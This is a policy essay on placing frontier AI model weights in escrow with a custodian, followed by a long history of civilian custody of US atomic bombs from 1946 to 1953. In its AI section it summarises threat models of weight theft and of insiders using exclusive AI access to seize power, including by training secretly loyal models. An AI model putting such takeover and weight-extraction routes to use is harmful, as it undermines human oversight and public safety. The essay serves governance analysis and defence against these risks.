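# Escrow of Frontier AI Model Weights with a Party Other Than the Developer

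## What it means to place model weights in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds something and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. Home buyers use escrow for deposits, and companies that depend on a supplier's software use it for the source code. If the weights of the most capable AI systems were placed in escrow, a government, a group of governments, a trustee or some other neutral custodian would hold the files that make up a model, and the company that trained the model could use them only on agreed terms.

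Proposals for placing AI model weights in escrow are few and mostly brief. The record is much longer for other things that somebody wanted to keep out of their users' hands, starting with American atomic bombs, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 placed with a civilian commission. Learning from that record first requires a clear idea of what a custodian of weights would be holding and whom it would be keeping it from.

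### Weights, and who can reach them

A large AI model is a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program changes the weights repeatedly until the function's output is close to what the developer wants. After that, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. The developer saves them to disk, so a finished model is a set of files. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimates that a frontier model takes up terabytes of storage. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and copying leaves the original in place.

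Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND cites a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who obtains the weights avoids that expense. They need only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND priced that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). RAND knows of one top model whose weights leaked and could not be recalled, and possibly of a second.

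A developer that keeps the weights on servers it controls, and lets customers send requests, can watch how people use the model, cut off abusers, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these controls over a copy that leaves those servers. The new holder can retrain the copy, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

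A fair amount of work inside a developer uses the weights directly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the strictest of RAND's five security levels, lists training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (research into what goes on inside the model). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes some of the ways one developer guards its weights. Any request for access needs approval from a second person, who also works for Anthropic, and the network limits how fast data can leave, so that moving several terabytes out takes long enough for someone to notice. These controls are meant to stop most non-state outside attackers and unsophisticated insiders. Anthropic places "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, which it defines as anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights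 or can request temporary access.

Other companies also hold copies of model weights. Anthropic sells its Claude models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a documentation page for Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock, after a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the developer's software into an account that Amazon's own team owns and operates and that the developer cannot access. Earlier Amazon documentation, quoted in a reply in the user forum thread *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, used the phrase "escrow account" for the place where developers upload their models. The phrase fits loosely at best, because the separation keeps customers' prompts away from the developer, which still has its own weights and can use them freely.

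People disagree about how easily a cloud company could take those copies. Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the data centres that run them, and that a team backed by a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could get physical access to the machines and extract Claude's weights. He estimated a roughly 6% chance that, over the following year, any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applies the same protections in every cloud environment. Another reply from Anthropic's side was that the scenario is out of scope because executives at a cloud provider count as sophisticated insiders. Habryka thought this stretched the word "insider" badly. However the word is defined, a company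 that holds the machines also holds the weights in a sense, whatever the contract says.

### Custody, access and authority to use

A hospital pharmacy that keeps morphine in a locked cabinet has custody, which is possession of the drug. The doctor who decides which patient should have it never opens the cabinet but has authority to use, which is the right to decide that someone may use the drug. The nurse who receives a single dose and gives it to the patient has access, which is the practical ability to use the drug, but only for that dose. A thief who broke into the cabinet would gain custody and access without authority.

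Custody of an AI model, access to it and authority to use it are often separate. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, and were using models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which was available to them for roughly two weeks without the filters that block biological requests. The contractors had access without authority, but they never had custody, since nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic could therefore contain the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but it could not have ended the contractors' use if they had copied the weights.

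The same weights can also be released on different terms. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the company's products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have identical weights. Fable 5 went on general release with broader filters, and Mythos 5 went to invited organisations. Because Anthropic held the weights, it set the terms for both and could have changed them. Escrow would take some of that power from the developer, and how much depends on what the custodian receives.

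### Three arrangements

In the mildest version, a deposit copy, the custodian receives a copy of the weights and the developer keeps its own. The model then survives if the developer goes bankrupt, loses its data or deletes an old model. *Proof of Retention*, an essay on preserving retired models, estimates that storing one costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies, which is well under 0.1% of what training cost. To be useful, the deposit would have to include the software that runs the model, as Amazon's copies do, and the custodian would need somewhere to run it.

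A deposit copy does not restrain the developer, which can still run, alter or sell its own copy. It also gives thieves a second target. *Proof of Retention* recommends a scheme that avoids the extra copy. The developer registers a fingerprint of the file, a short number computed from its contents, and periodically publishes a mathematical proof that it still has the matching file. An auditor would have to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the real model, since a developer could otherwise register a file of zeros and prove that it still has that. The scheme also only detects loss, so if the company collapses, the proofs stop and nobody has the model.

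Under exclusive custody, which is far more demanding, only the custodian has usable weights, and the developer sends its requests to machines the custodian runs. The custodian can log each request, refuse some, and cut the developer off. An executive who wanted to use the model in secret would need the custodian's help.

Escrow is difficult because developers need to keep using the weights. RAND judged that most uses do not need flexible read access to the full weights, so ordinary questions and answers could pass through a narrow interface. Fine-tuning and interpretability research are harder to do through such an interface, and a custodian that took them on would be running a large part of an AI company. The custodian would also have to start early, because if the model is trained on the developer's machines, the custodian has to trust the developer's claim that it kept no copy.

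Key custody is meant to avoid moving the weights. The developer stores them encrypted, so that they are useless without a key, and the custodian holds the key. The custodian needs no data centre, since an encryption key is short enough to write on a card. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version called "model locking". Special chips would encrypt the weights during training, and only authorised chips could decrypt and run the model. Researchers could train and test the model on those chips, but taking it anywhere else would require a key from an oversight body. The proposal is a few paragraphs long and relies on other controls, such as caps on the computing power used in training, to deal with risks that arise before there are weights to lock.

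The protection that key custody provides depends on where the weights are decrypted. A model cannot run on ordinary hardware while its weights are encrypted, so at some point they exist in readable form in a chip's memory. If the developer can read that memory, it can save an unencrypted copy the first time the custodian releases the key, and withdrawing the key later will not stop it from using that copy. The arrangement therefore needs secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read. Secure enclaves are not yet fully reliable. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), even the most advanced deployments depend on dozens of components, and a compromise of any one can expose the weights.

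So exclusive custody and key custody, unlike a deposit copy, can restrain a developer if they work, but the restraint covers only one model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that the know-how behind AI systems, unlike weights, is not contained in any single file. Some of it is in people's heads, and a brief conversation can pass it on. A developer that still has its staff, data and chips can train another model, so a custodian who wanted lasting control would also have to watch for that.

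### The danger from insiders with exclusive access

Better security at the developer might prevent theft of model weights, so the case for placing them with another party is strongest if the developer's own leaders might misuse them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest statement of that concern.

Their argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They estimate that a company with such a system could run millions or billions of copies by 2030. If everybody had the same systems, this would not obviously help anyone take over a country, since rivals could use theirs to resist. The danger comes from a gap between the AI that a few people can use and the AI available to everyone else.

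They then give reasons to expect a gap. Rising training costs are reducing the number of developers, and a government might merge those that remain into one national project. Once AI can do AI research, the leader may pull further ahead. Developers already use new models internally for months before release, and they are likely to hold back the most dangerous capabilities for longer, for good safety reasons. If progress speeds up, a delay of a few months could mean a huge difference in capability.

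Access may narrow inside the leading project too. Tighter rules would shut out ordinary employees, while a chief executive, or a head of state citing national security, could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use. A company whose AI does the research also no longer needs to give hundreds of researchers access to its best model, and the few people who still have access could conceal how good it is.

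The last step is turning access into power. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe ways to seize power without their cooperation: hacking the military's autonomous weapons, building new weapons in secret with automated labour, or training later models to be secretly loyal to one person and waiting for governments to adopt them. AI might also help with a more traditional takeover by finding legal loopholes and winning elections by wide margins. They note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

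Some of the steps have more support than others. There is now decent evidence that the strongest models can stay inside a company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model that was stronger than those it sold and that it had no plans to release. The company also said it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. But it did disclose the model, and nothing in the episode suggests that only a handful of executives had access to it. The later steps are still a forecast, and they depend heavily on how large a lead one group can get and how long it can hide that lead, though the three authors think the risk is serious even with several comparable companies.

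They want rules that stop AI systems from assisting a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and security that holds even against senior executives. They also want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, such as auditors, government safety institutes and legislators, with more than one of these parties doing the monitoring. They do not propose escrow. The closest they come is suggesting that developers store a fingerprint of each new model in several safe places, so that people can check whether anyone has tampered with it.

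Shared access lets more people use the model so that no one has it alone, while escrow adds a party who can refuse its use. An escrow with a single custodian could recreate the problem of exclusive access, especially if the custodian is a government, since heads of state and senior officials are on the authors' list of likely plotters. Anthropic already supplies versions of Claude for national security work on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and in February 2026 it stated that it did not monitor their use. Model locking, as proposed in 2025, restricts deployment and transfer but lets researchers run the model inside the secured environment, where an executive with exclusive access could still use it.

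Whether a given escrow would help therefore depends on particulars, and the same questions apply to a bomb, an encryption key or a model:

- Who physically holds the thing, or the key to it? A legal title is worth little if someone else has the working copy.
- Who may use it, and who decides that they may?
- Who can change the terms? A custodian whom a president or a board can replace by letter holds the weights only for as long as that person likes the arrangement.
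- Who does the daily work? Those who load the weights and repair the servers may end up with access that nobody ever decided to give them.
- What happens in an emergency? Someone has to decide that there is one, and the weights then either stay locked or come out, possibly with no way of putting them back.

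## The Atomic Energy Commission as keeper of the bomb, 1946 to 1950

The US Army built the first atomic bombs and still had them when the war ended. On 1 January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five civilians, took ownership of them. For a little over three years the AEC had, on paper, exclusive custody of the bombs, and the armed forces that would have to drop them had none. Unlike the schemes for AI, this arrangement kept the bombs from their user rather than their developer, because the AEC also designed and made them.

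### How the bomb came to civilians

In October 1945 President Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which the Army had helped draft. It proposed a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy administrator, and would have allowed serving officers to fill any of these posts. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the two full-time jobs as an apparent back door to military influence. Some of the best-known physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, thought the bill acceptable. Many of the scientists at the wartime laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge did not, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They had put up with military control of research during the war but saw no reason for it in peacetime, and they particularly disliked the penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security breaches.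 Their lobbying slowed the bill, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up with a parliamentary manoeuvre.

Truman then withdrew his support. On 20 December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill that gave the whole programme to civilians. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, opposed it. According to the Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, he thought its security provisions were weak and the military presence too small, and he objected specifically to civilian custody of the weapons. The Senate approved the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

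Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the President appointed the AEC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent. The AEC owned all fissionable material in the country, and section 9 required the President to transfer to it every atomic weapon and weapon part the government had. The armed services could still influence the AEC in several ways. An officer headed its Division of Military Application. A Military Liaison Committee of Army and Navy representatives had a right to be consulted on anything it considered military, including the storage of bombs. If the committee thought an AEC decision harmed the services, it could complain to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, who could take the matter to the President for a final ruling. Congress set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee all of these bodies.

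### A clause that left custody to one person

Civilian custody was conditional. Under section 6, the President "from time to time may direct the Commission" to deliver fissionable materials or weapons to the armed forces, in whatever quantities and for whatever use "he deems necessary in the interest of national defense".

The sentence puts no limit on how many weapons the President may hand over, or for how long. He does not have to declare an emergency, ask Congress or get the AEC to agree. The Act lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing a commissioner, but it let the President take the bombs from the whole commission on his own judgment. The Defense Department's general counsel read the clause just as broadly in April 1950, advising that the President could order the transfer of whole bombs or parts of them and that no law prevented the department from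 accepting them. Civilian custody was therefore a presidential policy, which Truman favoured but a successor could end by letter.

The clause covers custody but not authority to use the weapons. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the Act contains nothing about using them, although people often cite it as the legal basis for the President's power to order a nuclear attack. In the spring of 1948 Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, was still asking who would give such an order, and he suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, might do so. That September a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, reserved the decision to the President. Until then, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) notes in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the services' lack of custody meant in practice that they lacked access to the bombs. The AEC's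 possession of the bombs therefore partly substituted for a rule about their use.

### Brereton's letter and Bradbury's answer

The division of responsibility was muddled from the start, particularly at Sandia Base outside Albuquerque, where a branch of the Los Alamos laboratory assembled and tested weapons. According to *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the AEC by Hewlett and Duncan, Colonel Gilbert Dorland was personally responsible for the weapon materials there and took orders about them from the AEC's general manager. In everything else he answered to the general commanding the base, who answered to Groves, by now the head of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the services' joint organisation for atomic weapons. In August 1947 the AEC and Groves agreed on a joint directive that made this arrangement workable day to day. Groves would have preferred to ask the President to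 transfer all the weapons to the services. He also pointed out that the AEC's local manager could not really be responsible for the stockpile unless he commanded the troops who guarded it.

On 12 November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, that if the services were to be ready to use the bombs at all times "it is necessary that they have actual custody of the completed weapons". The AEC asked for more detail. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Atomic Arsenal*, the committee replied in December that an atomic attack under the existing rules would need a complicated procedure involving two agencies, and that the services had to be free to place their weapons where strategy required. The committee conceded that the services did not yet have the staff or training to maintain the stockpile,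 and proposed a gradual handover.

Lilienthal passed the letter to Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, who opposed a transfer. The weapons in the stockpile, he wrote, were closer to laboratory devices than to production models. Wartime scientists had built them in small numbers, largely by trial and error. Assembling and testing them still required scientists with instruments more than technicians following a checklist. The Mark 4, the first design meant for regular production, would not be tested until the following spring. Bradbury did not accept that the military needed custody of the weapons to be ready to use them, since crews could train on dummy components. He also resented the assumption that the AEC was a procurement office for an operation the military meant to run.

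This argument was strong in 1947, when the services themselves admitted that they were not ready. But their unreadiness was temporary, and the AEC's policy was partly responsible for it. The services could not learn to look after atomic weapons without handling them, and the teams they were training had to work under close AEC supervision and return every bomb after each exercise. Admiral William Parsons, a veteran of the wartime project who sat on the liaison committee, thought it was time to drop the idea that only an Einstein could assemble a bomb. The AEC's own staff seem to have seen that the objection would not last. In a study in early 1948, they recommended that the AEC keep custody for the time being and reconsider the question in early 1949.

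### The two cases at their strongest

The matter could not wait a year because of events in Europe. Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and by April General Kenneth Nichols, who had replaced Groves at the special weapons project, was warning that the situation in Berlin could lead to war. The AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, flew to New Mexico to work out procedures for handing over the weapons in an emergency. He came back convinced that there would be "absolutely no delay" in the handover. Donald Carpenter, a businessman who had taken over the liaison committee from Brereton, hoped that the two sides could still make a joint recommendation to the President. In the last week of May he took his committee and most of the commissioners to Sandia and Los Alamos to hear the arguments.

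Bradbury now had a better case than in November, because tests in the Pacific that spring had made almost every component of the stockpiled weapons obsolete. If the services held the bombs, Los Alamos could not update them just by sending new parts. Many of the weapons would have to come back to be rebuilt, so any transfer would be temporary. He also argued that custody could not be separated from "surveillance", the regular inspection and testing of stored weapons, because inspectors found faults that led to better designs. He doubted that even the best military technicians could do that part of the job. He said that speed in a crisis depended on good procedures, not on whether the people following them were in the military.

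Nichols answered the next day with what he called basic military principles. A weapon that was part of a war plan had to be under a single military command, he said, and it became reliable only once the men who would use it in battle had taken it apart, repaired it and reassembled it. He added that the military had supervised construction of the new storage sites and was already running and guarding them. The AEC could still inspect the weapons and replace major components.

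During these meetings the liaison committee also gave the AEC a definition of the custody it was asking for. The *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), which the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) prepared, lists six duties:

- accounting for weapons and components, both nuclear and non-nuclear
- protecting them physically in storage
- carrying out operational and routine inspections
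- repairing components, where the custodian was capable of it
- making weapons available for training combat personnel
- making weapons available to scientists, so that they could improve the design, storage or use of the weapons

Five of these are part of storing weapons carefully, and the sixth was a concession to Bradbury. None includes the right to decide on an attack, and the services did not claim that right here. Carpenter concluded that the military could already perform every function except the developmental part of surveillance, which AEC scientists could do on visits. He also suggested a way to prevent unauthorized use of a bomb. The military would hold the weapons, but an order to take one out of storage would have to travel from the Secretary of Defense down two separate chains of command, so that no officer below the Secretary could issue it alone.

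At Carpenter's request, Nichols set out the military's reasons in a memorandum, arguing mainly for unity of command. The Constitution and the laws made the armed forces responsible for defending the country, and Nichols wrote that the line of authority should run "straight and clean" from the President, as Commander-in-Chief, to the units that would fight. If two authorities shared a single function, he expected confusion about who was supposed to do what to cause failures to act, even if no one was negligent. He also argued that planners needed to know exactly where the weapons were and what state they were in, and that a crew that had never handled the real weapon would lack confidence that it would work.

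The AEC's General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists that Oppenheimer chaired, leaned towards keeping civilian custody but mostly thought that the services could learn to do surveillance in time. It suggested transferring part of the stockpile, a sensible proposal, but neither side was interested. When the commissioners met the liaison committee on 18 June, Lilienthal refused to join the recommendation because a transfer "required a higher cost than its advantages justified". He said that the technical difficulties were real but that the main question was one of policy, which the President would have to decide.

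Some of the military's worries were less justified than they seemed. At a lunch on 23 June, Lilienthal told James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, that tests had shown a message from the President could reach Sandia within thirty minutes. Royall, who was there, seemed not to know that the emergency procedures existed. But Lilienthal conceded that if the United States wanted to keep bombs at bases in England, the AEC could not maintain custody of them there. The next day the Soviet Union cut the last land route for supplies to West Berlin, and American bombers soon left for Europe without atomic weapons.

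### Truman's refusal

Forrestal, the Secretaries of the Army and the Air Force, and all five commissioners met Truman at the White House on 21 July 1948. The meeting lasted fifteen minutes, according to the times in Lilienthal's notes, which the National Security Archive has published as *Meeting with the President* (1948). Carpenter annoyed the President by reading Forrestal's long letter aloud. In the letter, Forrestal gave four reasons for transferring the weapons to the military. He argued that divided control created an "unreasonable risk of mistake, confusion and failure to act" in a surprise attack, and that the people who would use the weapon needed to handle it in peacetime. He also argued that the military could store the components in better places, and that its experience with the weapons would help the scientists design new ones.

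Lilienthal handed over the AEC's technical paper without reading it out. He told Truman that the deciding issues were political, and that the President would weigh them as "Chief Magistrate" and not only as commander of the armed forces. He then read the section 6 clause aloud and said that if the President judged there was an emergency, the AEC could transfer the weapons effectively. Lilienthal was using the clause to argue for leaving custody unchanged, since Truman could move the bombs whenever he wanted and so did not need to move them now.

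Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, compared the services to salesmen who hear customers' complaints and help the manufacturer improve the goods. He also mentioned a scientist who did not think the country should use the bomb. Truman replied that he did not think so either, unless absolutely necessary. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," he said. It killed women, children and unarmed people, he explained, so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Royall complained that 98% of the money spent on atomic energy had gone to weapons, and said this spending made no sense if nobody was going to use them.

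Almost all of this comes from Lilienthal, who won the dispute and enjoyed describing how badly the other side had done. A much shorter account from the defence side, *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), also in the National Security Archive, does not mention the "military weapon" remark. It does record Truman saying that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he intended to keep it. The presentations may not have mattered much, because Clark Clifford, a close adviser to Truman, had told Lilienthal weeks earlier that the President was determined to keep the weapons in civilian hands.

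Truman's budget director, James Webb, advised him to leave custody with the AEC "at least for the present". Webb thought that the public favoured the existing arrangement and that the AEC was doing an excellent job. He pointed out that the Navy and the Air Force were still arguing over which would carry out an atomic attack, so it was unclear who in the military would take charge of the bombs. He also feared that foreign governments would see a transfer during the Berlin crisis as secret preparation for war.

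On 23 July Truman told Forrestal that he had decided against a transfer, citing "political considerations", but might reconsider after the November election. The next day he announced that he regarded all aspects of the atomic energy programme, including custody of the weapons, "as the proper functions of the civil authorities" (Truman Library, 1948). On 6 August Forrestal received a formal letter giving four grounds for the decision: public policy, the close relation between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing methods of custody and surveillance, and the general world situation.

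I think the military's case on readiness had some merit, but the thirty-minute message and the rehearsed handover greatly weakened it, at least for bombs stored in the United States. Its strongest point was that soldiers have to practise with the weapons they will use.

A transfer to the armed forces would also have left the bombs under civilian authority, since Congress had required in 1947 that the Secretary of Defense be a civilian. Lilienthal's best answer was that as long as another agency held the bombs, the armed forces could not drift into treating them as ordinary ammunition, because someone would first have to ask the President for a decision. That argument holds however skilled the soldiers are, but only if the President wants to be asked.

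### Who did the work

In its first months, the AEC held only a small collection of bomb parts. At a White House briefing on 3 April 1947, Truman learned that the stockpile was about 13 weapons, a number so sensitive that the written report left a blank for it and Lilienthal supplied it aloud. The figure shocked Truman. None of the weapons was assembled, and no competent teams were available to assemble them. Meeting the demand for instant access would therefore not have made a working bomb available at short notice, because neither the AEC nor the Army could have produced one that quickly.

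The AEC was short of people from the beginning. When Carroll Tyler took over as its manager at Los Alamos in July 1947, he had fewer than 400 AEC employees to oversee weapons work there and at half a dozen other sites. He relied on contractors for most of the labour. At Sandia the civilians depended on the Army for housing and buildings. The AEC also did not always know what was happening to its property. In November 1947 Commissioner Lewis Strauss found out only by chance that the Air Force and the special weapons project were about to hold a training exercise involving atomic weapons.

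After Truman's refusal, the AEC and the military worked to make any handover fast. In December 1948 they rehearsed one at Sandia, using code words sent from Washington and dummy bombs, and it went well. The Joint Chiefs meanwhile had the special weapons project train enough people to take over completely if the President changed his mind. In May 1949 the AEC agreed to run the storage sites jointly with the project. The AEC remained responsible for everything in storage or under inspection, while the project had custody of weapons released for training.

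By about 1950 the staffing of one permanent storage site, known as Site Baker, looked like this:

| Staff at Site Baker | Number |
|---|---|
| AEC personnel | 11 |
| Military assembly teams | 154 (two teams of 77) |
| Other military technical and administrative staff | 140 to 150 |
| Military security personnel | about 200 |

The soldiers, sailors and airmen inspected and maintained the weapons, converted them to newer models and retired old ones. They worked on the nuclear parts as well as the rest. The other storage sites worked the same way. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the AEC did not have the staff to do these jobs without military help and had no plan for doing them any other way.

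Of the six duties in the military's definition of custody, the AEC clearly kept the accounting. It supervised most of the others while military personnel carried them out. Eleven civilians could hardly have stopped some 500 servicemen, including all the guards, from taking a bomb, so their role fell well short of physical control. But they could make sure that nobody took one by mistake or without obviously breaking the rules, which has some value in an organisation that follows orders.

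The staffing also ended the technical argument for AEC custody. Bradbury had said that the services lacked the skill to look after the weapons, but by 1950 about 1,500 trained servicemen were doing so under AEC supervision. Two of the four grounds in Truman's letter, the efficiency of the existing methods and the link with research, had rested at least partly on the AEC's expertise. The research argument was weaker but still had some force, since scientists needed access to the stockpile, though Carpenter had already shown how they could have it without holding the weapons. Servicemen were now largely responsible for the efficiency that Truman had praised. That left the principle of civilian control, which the AEC had always called the more important argument, but the daily running of the sites did not support it.

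According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, military authorities at several sites held custody unofficially by early 1950. In March an AEC staff study recommended asking the President to give the Defense Department custody of the non-nuclear components and responsibility for routine maintenance of the nuclear ones. The Joint Chiefs agreed, and the first transfers took place that summer, after war broke out in Korea.

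## How custody of nuclear weapons passed to the military, 1950 to 1967

When Dwight Eisenhower became President in January 1953, the United States had around 1,000 nuclear weapons, and the AEC held all but a few dozen of them. When he left office eight years later, the country had about 18,000, and the military held 90% of them. *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) gives these figures and attributes the change to a long series of small presidential decisions, each about a particular batch of weapons or a particular place, rather than to any single decision.

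Congress did not vote on any of the transfers. The President authorized them under section 6 of the 1946 Act until 1954, and then under section 91b of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which kept the earlier provision almost word for word. The commissioners could advise him only if they were told of a transfer in time.

Wellerstein's figures for 1953 and 1961, together with others from the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), show how fast the stockpile grew while it changed hands:

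| Date | Weapons in the stockpile | In military custody |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1949 | 169 | None, except on loan for training |
| January 1953 | About 1,000 | A few dozen |
| Mid-1959 | 12,305 | About 82% |
| January 1961 | About 18,000 | About 90% |
| 1967 | About 31,700 | All finished weapons |

### Bombs without their cores

An atomic bomb in 1950 consisted of several tons of casing, explosives and electronics, plus a removable core of fissile material called the nuclear component, or capsule. The weapon could not produce a nuclear explosion without the capsule. The military could therefore keep the other parts near its bombers while the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept the capsules in the United States.

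Truman made the first permanent transfer on 14 June 1950, when he gave the armed forces 90 sets of non-nuclear parts for training. The special weapons project wanted to test whether its crews could keep assembling bombs for several days at the pace the war plans required. Eleven days later North Korea invaded the South, and the Joint Chiefs asked to store non-nuclear assemblies in England as well, for use in war rather than training. If war came, only the nuclear capsules would then have to cross the Atlantic, and a fast transport aircraft could carry them. The plan also required less airlift, which was scarce because of the fighting in the Far East. Robert LeBaron, who now chaired the Military Liaison Committee, persuaded the commissioners to take the request to the President themselves. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, saw Truman the next day,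 and he agreed. Twenty days later he approved storing more assemblies on Guam and on an aircraft carrier.

The sources give different months. The Defense Department office's history dates the two meetings to 10 and 11 June but also presents them as a response to the war, which began on 25 June. The meetings more likely took place in July, because Dean became chairman that month. The same history lists a presidential letter of 24 August about the transfer. The AEC's chronology also gives August. Samuel Belk of the National Security Council staff attached that chronology to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy* in 1961.

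By September, eleven assemblies were at sea in the Mediterranean. The Air Force and the Navy were responsible for the parts they held, but the AEC still had the capsules in the United States, so the services could not set off an atomic bomb unless the AEC first handed over a capsule.

### "An empty concept"

On 9 March 1951 the AEC met the liaison committee and learned that military personnel had for some time been inspecting the entire stockpile, capsules included. This surprised the commission, though it should not have, since servicemen already did most of the work at the storage sites. Dean said that AEC custody was "an empty concept" and that the "real problem" was how to divide the work of running the stockpile.

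Four weeks later, Dean found out indirectly that the Joint Chiefs had asked Truman for a small number of complete weapons, and he telephoned the White House. Truman invited him over on the afternoon of 6 April, but by then he had already decided to approve the request. According to *AEC and control of nuclear weapons*, a short history from the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Truman told Dean that Chinese and Soviet forces were building up around Korea and that he feared they were about to drive the Americans out completely. He wanted the bombs ready in case he needed them to prevent that.

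Truman made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, his personal representative for custody of the weapons, and in late June the Air Force took them to Guam. Dean was dismayed and, according to the AEC chronology, considered the transfer the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" for part of the war reserve. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in March. The AEC indeed did little of the work of custody, but as long as it held the capsules, the President had to direct a civilian agency to release them, and Dean evidently minded losing that requirement. He left the White House with the impression, but no promise, that Truman would bring the AEC and the State Department into any discussion of using the bombs.

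On 26 April the AEC and the liaison committee proposed giving the military enough capsules to match all the non-nuclear assemblies it had already deployed. The Joint Chiefs rejected the offer as "untimely" without explaining why.

### Readiness becomes the rule

In December 1951 the Joint Chiefs returned to Forrestal's 1948 argument, saying that divided responsibility for the stockpile harmed the country's best interests. In *Memorandum by the Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Dean)*, Dean (1952) answered that they had no evidence for this. The AEC had met every request for weapons to deploy abroad and had recently made the whole stockpile available for training. Both sides had tested the plan for an emergency handover and were satisfied that it would cause no delay.

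Dean also rejected a suggestion that the stockpile had outgrown the AEC's abilities. He wrote that the AEC had deliberately given servicemen most of the work so that they would learn to do it, and would otherwise have hired its own people. But he conceded that the military could now take over the maintenance, inspection and security of every weapon, including its nuclear parts. His remaining arguments concerned how a transfer would look at home and abroad, and the AEC's practical need to keep some weapons as a reserve and for modernisation work. His position was weak because much of what he cited to show that AEC custody did no harm also showed that the military could manage without it.

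Truman approved a compromise on 10 September 1952, on the advice of a special committee of the National Security Council. Under these "Agreed Concepts", the Defense Department would have custody of all atomic weapons outside the continental United States, and as many inside it "as may be needed to assure operational flexibility and military readiness". The AEC would keep the rest. The Defense Department would guard every storage site, whoever owned the contents, and the AEC would have access to weapons in military custody for technical purposes.

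The paper dealt separately with authority to use the weapons. If the President decided on an attack, he would authorise the Secretary of Defense to carry it out, under whatever conditions he chose. Wellerstein (2018) points out that this made it explicit that the Defense Department's possession of a weapon did not by itself permit anyone to use it. The AEC had wanted clear language on this, and had objected when the Joint Chiefs wrote that they, under the President, must decide where, how and in what numbers the military would use atomic weapons.

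The rule on custody was much looser. Nobody specified how many weapons readiness required, and in practice the Joint Chiefs worked out a number and sent it to the president for approval. Truman was cautious about approving. When the Joint Chiefs proposed in 1952 to store non-nuclear components in many more countries, he replied that he did not feel justified "in widening the area of risk", though he would listen if his military advisers had compelling reasons. Late that year the Defense Department considered requesting custody of the entire stockpile, but dropped the idea for the time being after consulting the State Department and the AEC.

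### Capsules to match

It tried again after Eisenhower took office. In May 1953 James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, sent him a recommendation from the acting Secretaries of State and Defense that the military should have all completed atomic weapons. *Memorandum for the President* (Lay, 1953) records that they wanted to choose the moment carefully, to limit the psychological effect at home and abroad, and that the AEC's chairman dissented.

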